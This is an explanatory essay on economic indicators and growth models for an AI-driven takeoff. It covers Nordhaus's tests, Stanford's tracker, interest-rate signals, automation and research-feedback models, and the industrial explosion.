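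A country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on every other country if those six months brought centuries of progress in weapons, but it would have only an ordinary advantage if they brought one year of progress. Cotra also thinks slowing AI down would be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

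No statistical office publishes this number. To calculate it, someone would have to decide how to average progress in batteries with progress in spacecraft, and what counts as a year's progress in a field with no obvious unit. Governments would also keep the most dangerous inventions secret. The measure would give early warning mainly if the slow view is right. On the fast view, physical technology changes very little while AI becomes vastly superhuman, so the point of no return could pass without showing up in this measure or in GDP.

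## Which economic statistics would reveal a takeoff, and what do they show now?

If machines were replacing human workers across the economy, other statistics would change along with growth. A larger share of income would go to the owners of machines, firms would put more of their investment into computers and software, and interest rates would probably rise. Some of these changes might begin well before growth reaches 15% or 30%, so economists have proposed tracking them as signs of an economic takeoff.

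### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus drew up the best-known list of such statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His "economic singularity" is the same thing as an economic takeoff. Information technology and AI improve until they cross some boundary, after which growth rises sharply as one improvement leads to the next.

Better computers do not guarantee a takeoff. In a draft of the same paper, Nordhaus (2017) calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet productivity growth in the wider economy had not recently sped up. He pointed out that consumers cannot eat the information an iPhone produces, and that factories also need labour, energy and raw materials. The most important factor is therefore the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace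 another.

Suppose capital earns 40% of national income and labour earns 60%. A standard formula for output is

*Y* = (0.4*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, both start at 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Now let capital grow 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 2, output grows 21-fold and capital's share of income rises to 87%. If σ is 0.5, output grows by only 66% and capital's share falls below 1%, because labour is now the scarce input and earns almost everything. In that case output can never rise above 1.67, however many machines people build.

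Consumers could also speed up growth by moving their spending towards the goods that technology makes cheap. Nordhaus showed that this could pull growth up towards the pace of the fastest-improving industries, but could not make it rise without limit. He looked for this shift in 89 categories of American consumption, with data going back to 1929, and found that spending had generally grown fastest where prices had risen fastest. People were therefore not moving their money towards the cheap goods.

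The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six further tests, which look for signs that machines are replacing labour in production.

| Statistic | What should happen in a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up, because machines multiply what an hour of work produces | Slowing |
| Capital share of income | It approaches 100%, because machines do what people used to be paid for | Rising by about 0.5% a year |
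| Price of capital goods | It falls fast, because machines get better at making machines | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | It rises, because machines accumulate so quickly | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | It rises, because this kind of capital improves fastest | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | It speeds up, because each worker has far more machines to work with | Slowing |

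In the example with an elasticity of 2, wages rise 4.6-fold even as labour's share of income drops from 60% to 13%, because the economy becomes far larger. This explains the last row, which may seem odd because a singularity is supposed to make workers superfluous.

Four of the six statistics were moving the wrong way or too slowly to matter. The capital share and information technology's share of capital were moving the right way, but at that pace each would take roughly a century or more to approach 100% or become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. "Not before 2100" is the forum post author's paraphrase of that conclusion.

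A commenter under the post agreed that the results are evidence against an early singularity, but objected that they rest on fairly little short-term data. On economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at somewhat less than 50%, which is still very high. The century-long estimates also assume that the capital share will keep rising at its present pace, but a singularity would by definition change that pace. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no takeoff was under way when he collected his data, before ChatGPT, but weak evidence about the rest of the century.

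### Stanford's tracker

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would become a running scoreboard, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now publishes something close to one. The lab launched its Takeoff Tracker on 10 June and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by the update of 1 July. It also broadened the target slightly, from explosive growth driven by AI to a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. Both are economic takeoffs, and the tracker doesn't measure what AI systems can do.

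The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also credits Nordhaus with six tests, but its list replaces capital prices and wages with productivity growth that the official accounts miss and the substitutability of capital for labour. It kept three of the six: productivity growth, the capital share, and information technology's share of capital. It dropped substitutability because nobody produces timely, consistent estimates that are easy to interpret, and unmeasured productivity for lack of regular data.

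Nobody knows which way a takeoff would move the ratio of capital to output. Companies might build many data centres before AI can do enough work to raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, the ratio would fall as each machine produced more and more. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity, but on Stanford's reasoning, the ratio could also fall once a singularity is well under way.

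The tracker has 12 indicators, all for the United States.

| Indicator | Grade | What the lab reports |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral in June, mild in July | Elevated, but not decisively unusual |
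| Capital share of income | Strong | Still rising, as it has for years |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
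| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Still rising, as it has for years |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

At launch, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. In July, six were neutral, four mild and two strong. In both months, the lab said it saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff. It also warned that the indicators could all be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth without proving that such growth was coming.

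The *network-adjusted capital share*, the least familiar of these measures, is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a robot for $100. It pays its workers $30, keeps $20 as a return on its own machines, and spends $50 on chips. Of that $50, the chipmaker pays $10 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners, and spends $10 on silicon. The silicon company splits its $10 equally between workers and owners. Owners receive $20 + $30 + $5 = $55, so the network-adjusted capital share is 55%. The factory's own wages and profits would give only 40% ($20 out of $50), because they leave out the highly automated chipmaker.

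If the share for robots reached 100%, robots and their suppliers could make more robots without paying anyone to work. The number of robots could then grow as fast as robots could build them. In 2026 the electronics industry showed no movement in that direction, which is fairly good evidence that the physical side of AI's supply chain still depends on people.

### How the tracker grades an indicator

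The lab compares recent figures with what might have happened without any transformation. It does this in five steps.

1. *Rescale the shares.* A share cannot go above 100%, so the lab converts each share *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 93%.
2. *Fit a trend.* It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model also allows for the fact that an unusually high figure tends to be followed by another high one.
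3. *Allow for error in the trend.* It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and fits a new line to each. The spread of these lines shows how far the original line might be off.
4. *Simulate the years after 2019.* For each artificial history, it generates later values that fluctuate around the line's level in 2010. The line does not continue upwards or downwards after that year.
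5. *Grade the real figure.* It averages the real data over a year and finds where the result falls among one-year averages of the simulated values. At or below the 20th percentile the evidence is "contradictory", from there up to the 80th it is neutral, from the 80th up to the 95th it is mild, and from the 95th upwards it is strong.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line puts productivity growth at 1.5% in 2010, and the simulated one-year averages follow a bell curve around 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 20th percentile is then 0.8%, the 80th is 2.2% and the 95th is 2.8%. If productivity has grown by 2.4% over the past year, that growth is at the 87th percentile, and the lab would call the evidence mild.

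A strong grade therefore shows how unusual a figure is. Growth of 3% could receive one, even though the usual threshold for explosive growth is 30%.

Some mild or strong grades should also turn up by chance. An indicator that had no trend and kept behaving as it always had would get one a fifth of the time, so 12 such indicators would produce two or three on average. The tracker had five at launch and six in July. If the indicators were independent and had no trends, six or more would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time. But they overlap a good deal, since several draw on the same investment in software and computers, and most of the high-scoring ones had trends.

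### Do the strong readings point to AI?

Both strong readings come from trends that began before generative AI. According to the lab's notes, the capital share and software and research as a share of business capital are continuing their historical upward trends. The simulated values stay at the 2010 level, so a steady trend can produce a strong reading without any change in pace.

A hypothetical share that was 30% in 2010 and rose by 0.2 percentage points every year, before and after ChatGPT, would reach 33% in 2025. If the simulated values were centered on 30% with a standard deviation of one point, the 2025 figure would be three standard deviations above the center and count as strong evidence. If the lab had instead extended the old trend to 2025, it would have expected 33%, and the same figure would be neutral.

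The lab chose the 2010 baseline for two reasons. The first concerns indicators that were falling before 2019. If productivity growth had been drifting down from 2% towards 1%, extending that trend would put expected growth below 1% by now, and a reading of 1% would look like an improvement even though it was historically poor. With a 2010 baseline, growth has to recover to an earlier level before it counts, which seems right.

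The lab's other reason is that it wants to treat a trend's persistence as evidence in itself. This is harder to accept if the question is what AI has done recently. If the takeoff is the late stage of a process that began with the first computers, decades of rising software investment are part of it, but the trend would look the same if AI had never had much effect. Stanford gives its two highest grades to much the same trends that Nordhaus saw, a rising capital share and a rising information technology share of capital. He took their slow pace as a sign that the singularity was a century away.

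The mild grade for information-processing equipment has a similar weakness. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that this equipment's share of all business equipment fell from 2000 until 2015 and has since climbed back to its early-2000s level. The 2010 baseline falls in the middle of that decline, so a recovery alone raises the grade, even though no takeoff followed the last time the share was this high.

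The lab promised a working paper with more detail on the method but had not published it by the July update. It would be useful to grade each indicator a second time, against the old trend extended to the present. An indicator that was strong against 2010 but neutral against the trend would suggest continuity, while one that was strong against both would be much more interesting.

None of the 12 indicators covers employment, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks separately in its Canaries Dashboard, using payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap is small among workers of all ages, whose employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.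 Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the workforce in the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the totals.

Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the shortage of junior programming jobs. A study of Denmark found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Another study attributed a drop in junior hiring to remote work. Even if AI fully explains the shortage, that would fall far short of showing that machines are driving growth on their own.

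### Why interest rates might rise first

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, could give an earlier warning than the other indicators because they depend on what people expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. If most people think this way, they save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise before the growth happens.

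The simplest version is a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/ε

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and ε measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and ε is 1, growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Economists usually put ε between 0.2 and 2. Even with ε at 2, growth of 30% would imply a rate of 16%, which would be extraordinary in a rich country.

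Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In the formula, it raises ρ. A belief that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone each year would add about five percentage points to interest rates. A jump in rates alone would therefore not show whether investors expect an economic takeoff or a catastrophe.

The yield on a ten-year bond depends on the short-term rates that investors expect over those ten years. Suppose they were certain that short-term real rates would be 2% for seven years and then, once AI had taken off, 31% for three. The ten-year yield would be about 10% today. If they gave this scenario only a 10% chance and otherwise expected 2% throughout, the yield would be about 2.55%, roughly half a percentage point above normal. So bond yields would make it obvious if investors were confident of explosive growth within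 ten years, but the small rise caused by a one-in-ten chance would be easy to attribute to something else.

#### Does expected growth really raise interest rates?

Chow and his co-authors tested the link using inflation-protected bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade. They also used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations for growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average.

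If that relationship held for much larger changes, an expected rise in growth from 1% to 30% would add around 15 percentage points to interest rates. Nobody can check this, because growth expectations were nowhere near 30% in any country in the data.

Changes in expected growth also accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so other factors mattered far more in normal times. Because the ten-year periods overlap and the four countries' economies tend to move together, the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. The 2023 version of the paper announced a test, based on new patents, of whether growth expectations cause rates to rise, but included no results.

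In the forum post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. According to the paper, markets were far from expecting a takeoff at the end of 2022. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6%, which on the historical pattern pointed to growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade.

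#### When rates fall instead

Chow and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions to the argument. If AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer on average, people may save more as a precaution. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. And if AI keeps inventing things worth buying, an extra dollar may be as valuable to a rich person in 2040 as to a poorer one today.

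Inequality may be the most important exception. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to shareholders. People who hold safe bonds may get none of those gains and may also earn less from their work, so they want to save more. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. If this is roughly right, low bond yields are weak evidence of whether investors expect a takeoff.

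Markets have tended to move in the direction Maresca's model predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI, and yields changed little around the other 13.

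This does suggest that investors take AI seriously enough to affect the price of assets unrelated to technology companies, but it's unclear what they expect from it. In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of some extreme outcome. Taken literally, the model implies that each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and all 30 together by about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and discuss several alternatives, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain. A third is that faster growth would make the American government's debts easier to repay and its bonds safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default didn't fall as this would predict.

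The result is fairly robust, since no single release accounts for it. Within 15 trading days of a release, yields moved closely in line with the change in the Metaculus forecast, but over 30 trading days the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

#### Why are real rates high now?

Real interest rates have nevertheless risen since 2020, enough for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab to change their grade from "neutral" to "mild" in July. The Lab described them the same way in its previous update, so they probably moved only slightly to cross the 80th percentile.

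In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined why most estimates of the natural rate of interest had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 dates with news about government borrowing and 26 with major AI releases, then added up how much the natural rate moved in the three days around each.

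It fell around the AI releases, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points depending on the model used to estimate it. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, which they think is probably an overestimate. News from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, accounted for none. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

Their method covers only event windows, so it would miss any gradual increase in investors' optimism about AI. But most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so AI cannot easily explain all of it.

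Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to push the natural rate of interest up, because firms will want to invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, so the central bank can keep rates lower without overheating the economy. Real interest rates could move either way in a takeoff, and nobody can identify why they have risen recently, so they deserve very little weight as an indicator unless they move a great deal, for example if the ten-year real rate reached 10%.

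### Growth and productivity

The indicators closest to the definition of an economic takeoff have the least dramatic readings. In Stanford's update of 1 July 2026, American output was growing at around its historical average, and neither labour productivity nor total factor productivity had moved far from recent levels. All three scored neutral, even though a modest but lasting improvement would have scored well against the 2010 baseline.

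The last American productivity boom shows how much output per hour can rise without a takeoff. According to *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026), the boom began about thirty years ago and lasted around eight years. Output per hour grew by an average of 3.6% a year, compared with 1.7% before, and ended up 14% above its old trend. Growth then fell back to its previous rate. Klein thinks another such boom is possible, but argues from the 1990s that real interest rates would already be higher if one were coming.

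A repeat of the 1990s rise in productivity growth would probably turn the labour productivity indicator from neutral to strong. In the invented example above, where the 95th percentile is 2.8%, a sudden rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 3.6% would push the one-year average past that threshold in about eight months. But at 3.6% a year, output per hour takes almost twenty years to double. Economists would need to see growth keep rising, to 5% and then 10%, before they could tell an economic takeoff from a second 1990s.

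## Why might a jump in AI capability hit the economy suddenly?

People who expect AI to transform the economy suddenly attribute the ordinary growth figures of 2026 to a scarcity of human workers, and they expect growth to stay slow until machines can do enough of the work to end that scarcity. They expect AI to replace labour, speed up research and then remove many of the obstacles to its own use. Their models mostly show that growth would become very high. Fewer show this happening within a year or two of a jump in capability, which requires extra assumptions.

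### Machines that can do all the work

An economy can build more machines whenever it can afford them, but it has to wait decades for more workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what growth models imply if AI removes this difference. Today, machines and workers are complements, so a second digger is of little use without a second driver. Rich countries have kept growing mainly by raising output per worker, by about 2% a year.

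Suppose instead that machines can do every job, including building more machines. Output then depends only on the stock of capital, and in the simplest model it grows at this rate:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

A country that saves 30% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year to wear and tear, and produces $1 a year for every $3 of capital grows by 5% a year (0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05). To grow by 30% a year, it would need an output-capital ratio of (0.30 + 0.05)/0.30, or about 1.17, so the same $3 of capital would have to produce $3.50 a year.

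Saving more could not close this gap. At the old ratio, even a country that saved everything would grow by only 28%. The required ratio is higher if machines wear out quickly, and would be 1.67 if capital lost 20% of its value each year.

A fully automated economy could still grow at only 5%, because explosive growth also requires machines that produce far more per dollar. Output per dollar would rise if robots and chips became cheaper, if better software let the same chips do more work, or if machines ran day and night. It would rise most if a cheap computer could do the job of a highly paid worker.

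Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap a digital worker would have to be for economic growth to exceed 30% a year. In their model, where people invest in both ordinary capital and digital workers, the most a worker can cost is $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. They estimated the actual cost at about $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a rough figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% would be enough.

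The estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain is very uncertain. If matching a person takes 10^16 operations a second, a digital worker costs $150,000, and the country would have to invest its entire output. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold error in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes negligible depreciation. If chips and machines lost about 30% of their value each year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

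Natural resources might slow growth without preventing an explosion. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. In one of their models, long-run output growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the income share of inputs that people cannot accumulate. Today that input is mostly labour, which has a share of about 67%, so technological progress of 1% a year supports output growth of 1.5% a year. If machines replaced labour and natural resources were the only such input left, with a 5% share, the same progress would support growth of 20% a year.

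These are long-run growth rates, and the models don't show how quickly an economy would reach them. Trammell and Korinek show that full automation could even arrive without any leap in AI. If it is possible to build a machine that can do all human work, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, however expensive it is now. This is a good reason to expect very high growth someday, but it is equally consistent with a change that takes a century.

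The change could take a long time even after the machines exist. Suppose they start by producing 1% of total output, and their output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. They would take 19 years to reach half of total output, and the whole economy would then be growing by 16% a year.

AI could start to affect the economy much faster if the hardware is already in place and only the software is missing. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, given software as efficient as the brain. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. If each digital worker added $100,000 a year to output, 10 million of them would add $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output. Raising world growth from 3% to 30% in one year would take about 270 million of them, which the chips could support by early 2030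 if capacity kept growing at the same pace. The later such software arrives, the more suddenly it could affect the economy, because there will be more chips to run it.

This would require companies to switch most of those chips to the new work almost at once, and to have enough useful work for them. Chips alone can't lay bricks or care for patients, so the case for a sudden effect is much stronger for office work than for the whole economy.

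#### A one-off gain could be enough

Growth could also explode for a time even if people remained essential for some tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people do the other 10%. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so doing too little of any one limits total output. Output still rises 100-fold. It rises tenfold because ten times as many people work on each remaining task, and tenfold again because AI does practically unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, which therefore no longer limit output.

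If this gain took ten years, output would grow by an average of 58% a year. If it took fifty, growth would be less than 10% a year and never explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this argument as their weakest and concede that long delays are possible. They also point out that the argument assumes practically unlimited AI labour. If AI could supply only nine times as much work as people now do on each task, output could rise tenfold at most, even with full automation.

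### Research that speeds itself up

AI could also raise growth by making new technology arrive faster. A standard model of research is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^φ

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make further progress easier and negative if the easy ideas have already gone.

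Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(φ−1). If the number of researchers is fixed and φ is below 1, growth slows as technology advances. But if AI does the research, better technology also means more researchers. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ+φ−1), which rises over time when λ + φ is greater than 1 and falls when it is less than 1. This is a more precise version of the question Good's intelligence explosion left open, whether each round of improvement brings a larger one.

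Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long powered the tools engineers use to design better chips.

Change can be gradual even if the sum is above 1. Suppose λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, so the sum is 1.2, and the first doubling of technology takes one year. Each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take almost six years, and the eleventh takes three months. If the sum were 2, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and technology would reach its physical limits in under two years. If the sum were 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

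#### What do the estimates show?

Researchers often report the ratio λ/(1 − φ), called the returns to research. It is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. The estimates below come from Trammell and Korinek's survey and from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Field | Returns to research | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 0.33 | Trammell and Korinek |
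| Whole economy, corrected for a fall in researchers' average ability | About 0.6 | Trammell and Korinek |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.2 to 1.26 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chips | About 5 | Trammell and Korinek |

The correction in the second row matters because companies can copy the AI that is best at research, whereas human research fields have had to recruit less able people as they have grown. The figure for chips is probably too high because it assumes that the industry did not benefit from advances elsewhere.

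If the whole-economy figure of 0.33 is right, automating research would not produce explosive growth while people still did the other work. In Trammell and Korinek's version, it would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half. Progress could still come in a burst first, as companies moved computing power into research.

Explosive growth is much more plausible if machines do the production as well as the research than if they do the research alone. Higher output would pay for more machines, which would do more research and make more goods. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that returns to research of 0.32 would then be enough for explosive growth, provided that doubling the number of machines raises output by at least 60% with no improvement in technology.

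The figures for AI software are higher, but too close to 1 to settle the question. Tadepalli studied whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over the remaining research tasks quickly, because otherwise the tasks that only people could do would hold up the rest. AI would also have to do more work per chip, because otherwise companies would spread the same computing power ever more thinly over the newly automated tasks.

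Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for the first condition and 1.07 for the second. Both have to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The 95% ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either condition could fail. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. How quickly AI is becoming more efficient at a fixed task accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other factor. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

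A return of 1.07 would also produce a very gentle explosion at first. Tadepalli's formula implies that each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the pace of progress by only about 5%. The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, and leaves out shortages of the computing power needed for training and experiments. It also describes a capability takeoff, which might not affect the wider economy for some time.

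#### From AI research to the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the links between AI research and the rest of the economy. In the model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

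Suppose, for example, that the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to chip quality multiplied by software quality, and that each field has returns to research of 0.6. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but every extra researcher can help improve both, so their returns add up to 1.2 and progress accelerates.

In the paper's simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the equations reach a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite. Real growth can't be infinite, but the simulation implies that once software research no longer needs people, a small amount of automation elsewhere can be enough to make growth accelerate sharply. Bottlenecks don't prevent this acceleration if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

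Six years is very fast by historical standards, but slower than a year or two. The six years also begin only when software research is fully automated, and Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. The simulation is good evidence that a software breakthrough could spread through the economy by way of research. It is much weaker evidence about when this would happen, because the result depends on recent trends in AI continuing and on how quickly other industries automate.

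#### A century of progress in ten years

Technological progress could speed up greatly even if research never became self-sustaining. William MacAskill, who took the fast-growth side of the 2026 bet, makes this case with a co-author in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They set λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4, which gives returns of only 0.31. But companies can keep buying chips and improving AI even without help from progress in the wider economy, and research effort would then grow without depending on the feedback loop.

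MacAskill and his co-author calculate that a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over a decade would produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. In their cautious scenario, once AI's research effort matches that of human researchers, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. To allow for slow physical experiments, they raise the increase needed for a century's worth of progress to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

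The weak point is the assumption that a vast number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to try a change, see what happens and then try the next one.

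The standard formula has no such limit. With λ at 0.75, multiplying the number of researchers by ten million makes progress almost 180,000 times as fast, at least until ideas become harder to find. Trammell argues that the outcome also depends on how quickly people or AI systems improve the tools for dividing up research, such as accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of agents. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or progress settles at a higher steady rate instead.

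MacAskill and his co-author test a version of this objection in a footnote. If each extra researcher helps less as their numbers grow, the ten-million-fold increase raises technological progress to about 20% a year, a little more than ten times the usual rate, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that their conclusion is then no longer clear.

A jump in AI capability can affect the economy suddenly through research only if experiments are quick or can be run side by side, which is much more plausible in mathematics and software than in drug development. Someone must also put the discoveries to use, since a brilliant battery design adds almost nothing to output until a factory makes the battery.

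### AI that removes the obstacles to its own use

A new technology usually spreads slowly because people have to build equipment, reorganise firms and get permission. Those who expect a sudden effect think sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work itself. It could design robots, direct the people who assemble the first ones, and run new companies. A company run by AI from the start has no old factory to rebuild and no staff to retrain, so it could take customers from slow competitors without waiting for them to change.

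MacAskill and his co-author call the physical side of this process an *industrial explosion*. Once robots and AI can do almost all skilled work, factories can make the parts for more factories, power stations, chips and robots. The supply of human workers no longer limits how fast industry can expand, and it can keep doubling until natural resources run short.

They estimate the pace from how much a robot's work might be worth. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. Suppose it does the job of a worker who earns $50,000 a year, but for five times as many hours, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. Even after $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months. In the growth formula above, that is an output-capital ratio of 2.5, more than twice what 30% growth would require. This ratio applies only to the first robots, because it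 would fall as robots became common and the price of their work dropped.

Construction time gives a lower figure. The most advanced factories and power stations now take about one to three years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. For example, if automated factories could double their number in two years at full capacity, but used only 75% of that capacity to build new factories, their number would grow by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year.

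Both calculations describe growth after the process is well under way. MacAskill and his co-author expect the start to be relatively gradual, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They put current production at perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every six months, it would still take more than eight years to reach a billion a year. Outside investment could speed up the early years, and carmakers could convert existing factories. Costs should fall too. If the price of humanoid robots fell as the price of solar panels has, by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a 100,000-fold increase would make them about 97.5% cheaper.

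The upper limit on industrial growth could be extremely high. Fruit flies have brains, senses and limbs, yet in good conditions a population of them can double its total mass in less than a week. This is evidence that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but it doesn't help estimate how soon industry could do the same.

#### Could governments stop it?

Governments could still refuse planning permission, but MacAskill and his co-author argue that not every country has to agree. If one country waived its planning rules and doubled its industry every couple of years, it would soon have most of the world's factories, and its rivals would face strong economic and military pressure to do the same.

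Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument from history. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machinery to keep its industrial technology to itself. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They consider it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth.

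But the English bans lasted about sixty years, and industry took decades to spread even where nobody prevented it. The example shows that governments struggle to keep a valuable technology from spreading, which is a reason to expect high growth eventually. It is weak evidence that growth would rise within a year or two. For growth to rise that quickly, at least one large economy would have to let AI companies build almost immediately, and the equipment would have to be quick to make.

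### Epoch AI's model of the whole process

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) combines much of this in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. As effective computing power grows, AI can do more tasks and do them more cheaply. Digital workers then produce output alongside people and ordinary capital, and part of that output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

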